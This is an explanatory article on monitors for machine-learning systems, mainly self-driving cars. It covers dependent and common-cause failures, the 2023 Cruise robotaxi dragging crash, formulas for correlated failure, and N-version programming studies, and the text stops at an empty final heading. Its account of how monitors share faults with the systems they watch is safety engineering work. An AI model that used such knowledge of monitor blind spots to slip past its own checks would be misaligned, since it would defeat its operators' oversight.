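# Independent detectors for AI systems that would otherwise monitor themselves

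## What does it mean for an AI system to be its own monitor?

In safety engineering, a detector, or monitor, is anything that watches a running system for signs that something has gone wrong. It may be a program, a sensor, a second model or a person. An AI system is its own monitor when it has to detect faults that it can itself cause, or when it supplies the information the detector relies on. In both cases, a single mistake can create a danger and also prevent its detection.

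The problem is older than AI. Engineers of chemical plants and railways have long tried to keep protective equipment separate from the equipment it protects. Machine learning makes that separation harder. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a deep neural network can find pedestrians in ordinary camera images, so a detector without one has little to compare the first network's answers with.

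Suppose a car is driving itself down a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its cameras feed a neural network, which turns each image into an object list, a table with one row for the position and speed of each car, cyclist or pedestrian. The planning software uses that list to steer. Twenty metres ahead, a person crouches in the lane to pick something up, and the network produces no row for them. The planned path runs through that spot, which the car will reach in two seconds.

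Suppose the car also has an automatic emergency brake. If the brake works from the object list, it correctly calculates the time to collision for every row, finds no short one and does nothing. If the brake has its own radar, it may pick up an echo from something 20 metres ahead and stop the car. It could still miss a person, because a human body returns a weak echo and many car radars discard stationary echoes to avoid braking for manhole covers.

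### From detection to a safe state

The brake is an example of a safety function. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, quotes a standard definition of a safety function as one that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) represents it as a loop with a sensor, a logic solver that makes the decision, and a final element that acts. In its example of a pressure vessel, a valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. The time limit is part of the function, so a valve that opens after 10 seconds has failed.

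The pressure vessel is an easy case because its sensor measures the quantity that makes the vessel dangerous, whereas no sensor on a car directly measures whether a person is in the lane. Ferreira and colleagues examine this problem in an emergency brake. A laser sensor can detect an object but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a brake that relied on it would have to stop for everything. The brake cannot use raw camera pixels until a model has interpreted them. They conclude that designers should monitor the network that locates the pedestrians. That is sensible engineering, but dependence also tends to begin this way, because the object list already exists, contains the information the brake needs, and takes almost no effort to read.

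The usual terms for what goes wrong in such a chain come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure occurs when a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. In the street example, the fault is a gap in what the network learned about crouching people, the error is the missing row in the object list, and the failure occurs when the car drives on towards the person. The paper adds that when one component supplies another, the supplier's failure reaches the recipient as an external fault, as when a working brake relies on a wrong object list.

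A detector can also fail, either by raising a false alarm, which in a car means braking unnecessarily, or by missing a real failure. Its coverage is the share of the monitored system's dangerous failures that it catches in time.

The chain ends in a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that reduces the risk when a car cannot complete its trip. Which state is safe depends on where the car is. Standing still is fine at the kerb but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, so Ferreira and colleagues warn against assuming that emergency braking always works. A stop can also end too early. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) analyses the October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped and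 then dragged a pedestrian underneath it.

### Self-checks, dependent detectors and independent detectors

In a self-check, the camera network itself signals when its output deserves less trust. Typically it attaches a confidence score to each detection, and the car slows down when the scores fall. Some networks also learn, alongside their main task, to reject images they cannot classify reliably. The confidence score doesn't help with the crouching person, because the network produced no detection to score. Even when a network does detect something, Ferreira and colleagues note, it can be wrong with high confidence.

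Self-checks are still useful against other faults. A program that tests its own memory, or stops the car when a camera no longer sends images, catches many ordinary breakdowns. Avižienis and colleagues write that components with built-in error detection set a clear boundary on how far an error can spread. But a self-check cannot catch an error that looks, from inside the system, just like a correct result. For example, if the system fails to detect a person on an otherwise empty road, it produces the same object list as it would if the person weren't there.

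The brake that reads the object list is a dependent detector. It may run on its own computer, and a different team may have written it, but all its information comes from the camera network. A dependent detector can still catch some of the network's errors. One monitor in Ferreira and colleagues' survey looks for flickering, because a real object does not keep appearing and disappearing from one video frame to the next. If the crouching person is on the object list in one frame and missing from it in the next, this monitor can raise the alarm, but it can't do so if the person is never listed.

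In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues describe all detectors outside the model as independent components, meaning that a separate safety team can develop them without retraining the model. This is an advantage, but it is a much weaker property than independence of failure. The object-list brake, for example, can be developed separately but does not fail independently of the model.

For safety purposes, a detector is independent if it is no more likely to fail when the monitored system fails. The brake with its own radar comes close to this in the case of the crouching person, because whatever kept the person off the object list does not affect the radar echo. Zoox, a robotaxi company, has put a similar design on the road. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which reproduces the company's own text, describes an extra collision check that judges the main system's planned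 path with "its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene. The Next Web (2026) describes this power as a veto. However, Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) stresses that the framework rests on the company's own method and assumptions, without independent certification. Also, "own perception" refers to software, so the check could still use the same sensors as the main system.

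### Where dependence enters

Sharing an object list is only the most visible way for a detector to inherit a fault. Dependence can enter at any of these places:

- Sensors: low sun blinds the one camera that serves both the driving software and the brake.
- Interpretation of sensor data: the brake runs on separate hardware but takes its object list, missing person included, from the main network.
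- Computer and code: both programs run on one processor, and when it freezes the car loses its driving software and its brake together.
- Training data or model: two networks, each with its own camera, learned from the same street scenes, in which nobody crouches.
- Trigger: the radar brake works perfectly, but it switches on only when the driving software reports an obstacle.

A system and its monitor can fail together in more than one way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) separates cascading failures, in which one element's failure makes another fail, from common-cause failures, in which a single event or root cause makes both fail. The object-list brake is an example of the first, and the two networks with the same training data are an example of the second, although no wire connects them. Engineers call both types dependent failures, for which, as Semiconductor Engineering's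 *ISO 26262* explains, the chance of a joint failure is not simply the product of the separate chances.

A common cause can defeat a comparison that looks sound. ISO gives the example of a system with two temperature sensors that goes into a safe state whenever their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If something pushes both readings off by roughly the same amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the error goes undetected. Similarly, when two camera networks agree that the road is clear, their agreement is evidence only to the extent that they would not both have missed the same person.

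It is easy to overlook what triggers a detector, since the detector itself may be excellent. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a fault that led Zoox to recall vehicles in May 2025. A car that was standing still, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second or about to set off could, in rare cases, stop detecting a person lying right beside it and drive away. The car also had a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts the company's remote assistance staff, who guide the vehicle from a distance without driving it. That system covers a person whom the car has knocked down, but even a fully separate impact detector would miss someone who stumbles and falls next to a waiting car, because there is no impact.

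### Working as built, and built wrongly

The missing row in the object list can have two different origins. One is a functional insufficiency, in which the network works as designed but is not good enough for the situation it meets. ISO covers this in a separate standard, ISO 21448, because the older standard for car electronics assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. The insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if it omits an uncommon road sign that the car must handle, or in performance, for example if a sensor's range is too short. It causes no harm until some feature of the situation, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

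The other possibility is an implementation error, a mistake in code, configuration, wiring or data that makes the system behave differently from its design. Suppose a technician loads the camera calibration file for a different model of car. The network now detects the crouching person but places them two metres to the left, on the pavement, and the car drives on as before. The two cases look identical to a bystander, but the difference matters when choosing a detector. A radar separate from the camera network helps in both cases, but if its software reads its mounting position from the same wrong file, it can place its echo on the pavement too.

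Functional insufficiencies in neural networks often show up on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model learned from. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Its categories did not include dogs, so the network has no correct answer to give. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that learned from summer pictures may have trouble with winter coats. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous, though, and networks also make mistakes on inputs that closely resemble their training data. The crouching person could be an unfamiliar input or a familiar one.

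A detector can have functional insufficiencies of its own, as an example in ISO 21448 shows. A highway assistant steers the car while the driver must keep watching the road, and a cabin camera checks that the driver is watching. Harm requires an inattentive driver, one triggering condition that makes the assistant steer wrongly, and another that makes the camera miss the inattention. This combination is considerably more likely if a single circumstance, such as a low sun shining through the windscreen, can supply both triggering conditions.

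### Independent of what?

Calling a detector "independent" means little unless we specify which causes of failure we have in mind. Avižienis and colleagues treat dependence between two systems as a quantity, ranging from cases where any failure of one makes the other fail to cases where it never can. Most real pairs lie in between.

Whether a duplicate helps depends on the cause of the failure. Two identical computers protect against a burnt-out chip, assuming that hardware breaks down independently. They don't protect against a repeatable design fault, for which Avižienis and colleagues prescribe separate designs. A second copy of the camera network, on its own computer, would keep working if the first computer failed, but it would miss the same crouching person. Design mistakes are a significant concern. IEC cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery that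 traced 44% of the primary causes to the specification, and more than 60% to work done before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and the industries are different, but duplicate hardware doesn't correct a wrong specification in any of them.

Many designs fall between a plain copy and a wholly separate detector. Ferreira and colleagues report one that runs an object detector on images from two cameras and treats disagreement as a sign of a missed object. This guards against problems in one camera's view, but much less against a gap in the training data. Another design compares the network's interpretation of the scene with measurements from lidar, a laser ranging sensor. The lidar check does not rely on the camera's images, but it can only test geometry. It can show that something solid stands where the network reported open road, but not what the object is.

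A monitor can also depend on the system it monitors to carry out its response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a design for automated vehicles, has two run-time monitors that respond to a risk by reconfiguring the car or starting a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition. Both responses go through the driving system's configuration interfaces. If those interfaces failed together with the perception software, the monitors could detect the hazard correctly and still be unable to stop the car.

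Some dependence is tolerable. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence and observe that people often accept it without thinking. Car engineers examine dependence through dependent failure analysis, which Semiconductor Engineering describes as a search for single events or causes that could undermine the independence a system requires. For the radar brake, the search would find the battery, the hydraulics that the driving software also uses, and perhaps the calibration file. The battery and hydraulics appear on a wiring diagram, but the calibration file does not, and neither would a shared set of training images if the radar had its own neural network.

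## What happened when a robotaxi had to diagnose its own crash?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The fullest account is Cruise (2024), a filing with California's utilities regulator containing a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and parts of the technical analysis are blacked out. Koopman used both documents to reconstruct the crash second by second, and advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light.

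The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, and a woman began to cross there against her signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

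| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 s | The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 s | The robotaxi loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 s | She lands in its lane, about 6.5 m ahead |
| −0.41 s | The robotaxi's collision checker predicts an impact |
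| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h and classes the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| 3.8 s | Traction control responds to a slipping wheel |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
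| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) |
| About 2 min | A bystander's call reaches the emergency services |

### How the car lost the pedestrian

The robotaxi's lidar detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact, and the software correctly classed her as a pedestrian while she crossed its lane. It predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in front of it. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's road rules, which require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Speeding up also left the car less time to react to anything unexpected.

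The robotaxi's own predictions showed that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide. Exponent found that the planning software compared their paths with the robotaxi's path but did not consider that the two might hit each other. It therefore had no reason to expect either of them to change course. After the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the robotaxi detected her only intermittently, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her.

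The car then fell back on a cruder form of detection, which registered "occupied space" ahead without identifying what was in it. Cruise had programmed the software to assume that such an object might be a pedestrian, so the car braked, but so late that it slowed by less than 1 km/h before the impact.

Exponent calculated that a brake command at the moment the pedestrian landed in the lane would have avoided contact, even allowing for the lag in the brakes. That calculation leaves the software no time to decide, and Exponent doubts that a human driver could have avoided the collision. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) accepts that some delay may be unavoidable, but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced the harm.

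### A front impact classed as a side impact

The first impact might have injured her badly whatever the software did next. The dragging was a separate event that resulted from the car's diagnosis after the impact.

Cruise's collision detection system had to detect a collision and then choose a response. It correctly detected that the car had hit something. To choose a response, it estimated what the car had hit, on which side, and how serious the injury was likely to be. After a serious collision, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious one, it would make an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving out of traffic. The system classified this supposed side impact as less serious.

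The system inferred which side of the car had been hit from where its tracking had placed the object just before contact. By then the tracking had been unreliable for two seconds. The woman was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the neighbouring lane. The system placed her beside the car, concluded that it had been hit from the side, and chose to pull over.

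The collision detector was therefore a dependent detector, like an emergency brake that reads the main network's object list. The tracking failure delayed the braking and then corrupted the diagnosis of the crash. This dependence is particularly damaging after a collision. A car is more likely to hit someone when its tracking has failed, so a diagnosis that relies on tracking will tend to get its worst information when it is needed.

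Exponent found that the car's failure to recognise the object as a pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the system treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person. Cruise had no equally cautious default for when the system was unsure where on the car the impact had occurred. The finding suggests that such a default could have let the design tolerate the error.

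### The evidence that did not keep the car still

The wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. According to Koopman, the training data apparently contained no pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. He also cites the footage against the claim that only a sensor beneath the car could have prevented the dragging. His argument holds for this crash, but a side camera would not help if someone were completely hidden under the car.

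The wheels provided evidence that did not depend on cameras, lidar or tracking. The anti-lock brakes responded when the left front wheel ran over her. Two seconds after the car set off again, traction control responded because her body was resisting the car's motion. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from that of the other wheels that the car entered a "degraded state", Cruise's term for driving with a malfunction, and began to stop.

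No part of the software interpreted any of this as a trapped person. Even so, the wheel check probably prevented worse injuries, since Quinn Emanuel reports that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) to find a place to pull over. The check attributed the wheel slip to the wrong cause, but it relied on a source that the tracking failure had not affected. It was slow, however, reacting four seconds after the car had started moving again, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

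Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, with slightly delayed video and sound. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and said "you could see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, so this evidence is second-hand. If the notes are right, people understood within seconds that the car had hit a person, a fact its software never established.

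The staff could not act on that knowledge in time. The car had requested guidance but did not wait for an answer, and the staff's job was to respond to such requests, not to supervise the driving. Koopman concludes that the dragging was well under way before they could have intervened.

The bystander could not stop the car during the seven seconds it dragged the woman, but the bystander's call brought responders about eight minutes after the crash. They used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services.

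News of the dragging also spread slowly inside Cruise. The company first recorded a "minor collision", and it was 3:45 the next morning before an engineer, who had worked out what happened from the remote centre's data, sent the first company-wide message about the dragging. Chapman (2024) reported in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* that Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. According to the Department of Justice, Cruise also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

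### Why pulling over did the harm

A car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance, so there are good reasons for a car to leave the road when it is damaged or its software can't interpret the situation. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis in their way, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced Cruise's design. The investigators' published text gives only one reason for leaving the road, which is to reach a minimal risk condition.

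The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman points out that, despite the name, J3016 does not require the remaining risk to be minimal in any objective sense. Reaching that condition can also be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end in a safe place. The Cruise car did analyse its surroundings, but it got the woman's position wrong.

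The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to the definition for a different reason (Stanford CIS, 2022). Because J3016 lets the condition vary with the state of the driving system, a car that loses its sensors after hitting a deer can stop in a live lane and count as a success. Smith would separate what the system can achieve from what it should achieve, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. He argues that the car should normally stop outside the traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

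If applied without exceptions, Smith's standard would seem to favour the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian. It does allow exceptions, and a person under the car is surely one, but the car can only make that exception if it detects the person, so a better definition of the safe state still depends on a correct diagnosis.

Staying put isn't always the right response either. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes robotaxis from another company, Waymo, that stood in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. Designers also can't list every situation in advance. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the reasons for starting a minimal risk manoeuvre into failures, limits of the conditions the system was designed for, and events "unconsidered by design". A pull-over rule written for ordinary side impacts offers little protection in an event of the last kind.

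Reporting rules can also miss the problem. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the UN's rules for automated driving, points out that the rules do not require a report when a car reaches its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, or when conflicts occur on the way there.

### No broken part, but a wrong map

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car monitored itself for such faults, and that morning it had requested recalibration of its right front camera. Technicians cleaned the sensors and confirmed with calibration tests that the problem was gone. The car was not in a degraded state when it reached the junction.

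The robotaxi's tracking and collision diagnosis had functional insufficiencies because they could not handle a person lying against the front bumper. No component was broken, so checks for broken components could not detect the problem.

The car's map also contained an error, which Exponent lists as a contributing factor. When the car stopped at 1.78 seconds, it was already in the outermost lane, which was the only location requirement for the pull-over. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and looked for another. The map error and the side-impact misdiagnosis were independent, and together they caused the car to start moving again.

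The wrong label was an error in the car's map data, so it is compatible with Exponent's finding that no hardware or software failed. The software read the map correctly, so it would have passed a check on the software alone. Finding the error required comparing the map with another source, such as a camera's view of the flexible posts between the lane and the cycle path. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that a car must still behave safely after a crash.

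### How rare was it?

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it. Quinn Emanuel reports that Vogt called the crash extremely rare and an "edge case". Other staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". The crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving.

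After three weeks of simulations and a review of past driving data, Cruise later estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The report still calls the crash a "singular incident".

Koopman replies that rarity does not make a risk acceptable when the harm is severe. Road deaths are rare enough that statisticians count them per 100 million miles. Koopman also disputes that the event was unforeseeable, since cars do throw pedestrians into other lanes. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that there are so many kinds of rare event that their combined risk can be large even if each is very unlikely.

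Cruise's estimate supports this reply when applied to a fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that 950 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year, or 47.5 million miles in total. Cruise's range of one such collision per 10 million to 100 million miles then implies between one every two years and nearly five a year. The crash also came early for an event this rare. The chance of at least one in the first five million miles is about 5% at the lower rate and 39% at the higher one. A single crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it gives little reason to favour the lower one.

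### What the recall changed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. On 2 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles to update the collision detection system. Cruise stated that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

The filing does not explain how the new version reaches that decision. The remedy was only a software update, so it added no sensors, and the filing does not claim that it repaired the tracking or the map. The update may have been enough to prevent a repeat of this crash. Whether it would have worked for a person in a different position depends on whether the updated system still relied on tracking to locate the impact, which the filing does not specify.

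### What an independent detector would have needed to sense

At 1.78 seconds, the car needed to determine whether anyone was under it or touching it. An independent detector would have needed evidence that did not pass through the object tracking. Contact sensors in the bumper could have shown that the blow came from the front. The wheels and brakes had already responded to something under the left front tyre, and a sensor facing the ground beneath the car could have covered a person hidden from the side cameras. Each of these needs only to detect an obstruction where the road should be empty, without identifying it as a pedestrian.

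The car's earlier tracking could also have helped. The car had tracked a pedestrian for half a minute, then lost her a few metres away without detecting that she had left. Koopman recommends that software keep accounting for people who disappear from tracking. A record of such people would not be fully independent, because it comes from the same sensors and models, but it would date from when they were still working.

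Waiting would have been a simpler protection. The car set off a twentieth of a second after it stopped, although its software already assumed that whatever it had hit might be a person. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. If the car had stayed still for just over three more seconds, the remote staff would have been connected before it moved. They would then have needed a view of what was under the tyres and time to understand the scene, which Koopman says could take tens of seconds or longer.

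A stopped car blocks a lane, and another driver may run into it. Koopman still considers a brief wait justified after a collision, whatever the public pressure to clear the road, and would not let the car move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. Under his rule, failing to detect the woman would have kept the car stopped, whereas Cruise's rule allowed it to drive on.

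## How much protection does a second detector add if it can fail with the first?

A contact sensor in the bumper might have kept the Cruise robotaxi stationary after it hit the pedestrian. The sensor's value would depend on how often it fails and whether it tends to fail in the same collisions as the car's tracking. Combining these two factors in one formula shows that even a weak tendency to fail together can cancel most of the protection a good second detector seems to offer.

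### The formula for joint failure

In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a protective system has to act. For an emergency brake, a demand might be a person in the lane. Let p₁ be the share of demands on which the monitored system fails, and p₂ the share on which the detector fails. Let P be the share on which both fail, making an accident possible.

If the two failed independently, P would simply be p₁ × p₂. To allow for dependence, let X₁ equal 1 on a demand where the monitored system fails and 0 on any other, and define X₂ in the same way for the detector. The average of X₁ is then p₁, and the average of X₂ is p₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both fail, so its average is P. Statisticians call the difference P − p₁p₂ the covariance. Dividing it by the standard deviations of X₁ and X₂, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation, ρ (the Greek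 letter rho). Solving for P gives:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence, and the second is the amount that correlation adds. If ρ is zero, the second term disappears. If ρ is negative, the detector tends to work where the monitored system fails, and P falls below the independent rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) derive this formula for pairs of language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, and find a correlation of about 0.25 between the models' errors in their tests.

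P also cannot exceed min(p₁, p₂), the smaller of the two failure rates, because the two components cannot fail together more often than either one fails. P reaches this limit when every time the more reliable component fails, the other fails too.

Suppose a camera network misses 10% of hazards and the detector misses 5%. The table gives the joint failure rate and the detector's coverage at three levels of correlation.

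| Correlation | Both fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 75% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows when tested alone. A much worse detector that missed 20% of hazards but failed independently would let through 10% × 20% = 2%, which is less than the better detector lets through at a correlation of 0.3. Giving up some accuracy for independence can therefore be worthwhile, but Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse checker may make so many more errors that the benefit disappears.

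Correlation matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose the network and the detector each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in a million. With a correlation of only 0.1, both fail on about 1 in 10,000, roughly 100 times as often. When both failure rates are small and equal, the correlation is almost the same as the chance that the detector fails given that the network has failed. At a correlation of 0.1, the detector therefore misses about one network failure in ten, even though it fails on only 1 demand in 1,000 overall. Making both components ten times more reliable would cut the rate of joint failure by a factor of 100 if failures were independent, but only by a factor of about 10 if the correlation stayed at 0.1.

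### Why separately written programs fail together

Engineers once hoped to keep the correlation near zero by having separate teams write the programs. N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, runs several versions and takes a majority vote. It was expensive, so it was used mostly in safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again, now that language models make extra code cheap.

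The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar echoes for a simple anti-missile system and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

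The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The dependence varied between pairs of programs. Version 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times in the million cases, and version 25, from Irvine, failed 97 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.2, but there were 94. If version 25 had been the main system and version 3 its detector, the detector would have caught only 3 of the 97 failures, despite being right 99.8% of the time. The correlation between the two versions' failures is only about 0.2. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same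 case as any of the nine Virginia programs.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. That mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. The first version also failed in all 37 of those cases, so the overlap reached the upper limit in the formula. Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

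The exact numbers deserve some caution. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. A program counted as failing a case if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs that "failed together" may have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would have revealed. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations assuming independence predict, not that it is useless.

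Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even when the teams that wrote them had no contact, because some demands are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on demand x. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all demands, this is p² plus the variance of θ, where p is the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard, so in practice joint failures are more common than the p² that independence would predict.

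For example, suppose that 99% of demands never make any program fail, and that each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall. Both fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard demands, which is 1 demand in 10,000 overall. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on only 1 demand in 1,000,000. This is the same hundredfold increase as before, with a correlation of about 0.1, even though the teams shared no code, data or ideas.

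Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the joint failure rate becomes pA × pB plus the covariance of the two functions. The covariance depends on whether the same demands are hard for both methods. If low sun causes all of a camera's failures and clutter from metal objects causes all of a radar's, and the two never occur together, the joint failure rate is zero. Deliberately different designs can therefore, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent, as Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Separate teams using the same method cannot achieve this on average, because the covariance is then the variance of a single difficulty function, which is never negative.

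The covariance is much harder to estimate for a real system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini wrote in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems* (2000) that researchers had found no simple way to bound the correlation between two channels, and that assessors therefore have to evaluate the pair as a whole. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), they wrote that several safety-critical systems with diverse software had worked without any reported catastrophe due to software design faults, but that too little data was public to judge whether the same effort spent elsewhere would have achieved more. Airbus used diverse software in its flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to prevent mistakes in the requirements.

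Even identical copies do not always fail together. The same review cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronized copies of the same software. The second copy survived 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only in particular internal states that the two machines did not share. An identical second copy therefore helps only with intermittent faults.

### A backup simple enough to be perfect

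In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a special case in which multiplying two probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with two protection systems, either of which can shut it down.

The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so the assessors asked only that it fail rarely. The original requirement was no more than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulator later accepted 1 in 1,000, after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and does not depend on software. It is so simple that it could plausibly have no design faults.

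A demand that is hard for the complex system, A, may also be hard for the simple one, B, so the usual approach of estimating how often each fails and multiplying the two rates would be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby replace B's failure rate with pB, the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

The reactor fails to shut down only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault. The chance of disaster is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault depends on how people built it and does not change from one demand to the next. If A fails today, that may be a sign that today's demand is a hard one. But once we know pA (the chance that A fails on a random demand) and pB (the chance that B has a fault), A's failure gives us no further information about whether B has a fault. The two events are therefore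 independent, and the chance of disaster is at most pA × pB.

The result is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. With this assumption, the assessor doesn't need to know which demands are hard for each system.

In practice, nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor who sees A fail in testing may begin to doubt whether the engineers understood the requirements for either system. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a separate probability, C, that something common to both systems makes them fail. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, which gives about 2 failures in 100,000 demands.

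Half of that total comes from C. If the engineers improved both systems until pA and pB were each 1 in 10,000, the product would shrink a thousandfold, but the total would only halve. Beyond a certain point, improving either system further helps less than rechecking the requirements and any parts the two systems share.

#### What the product leaves out

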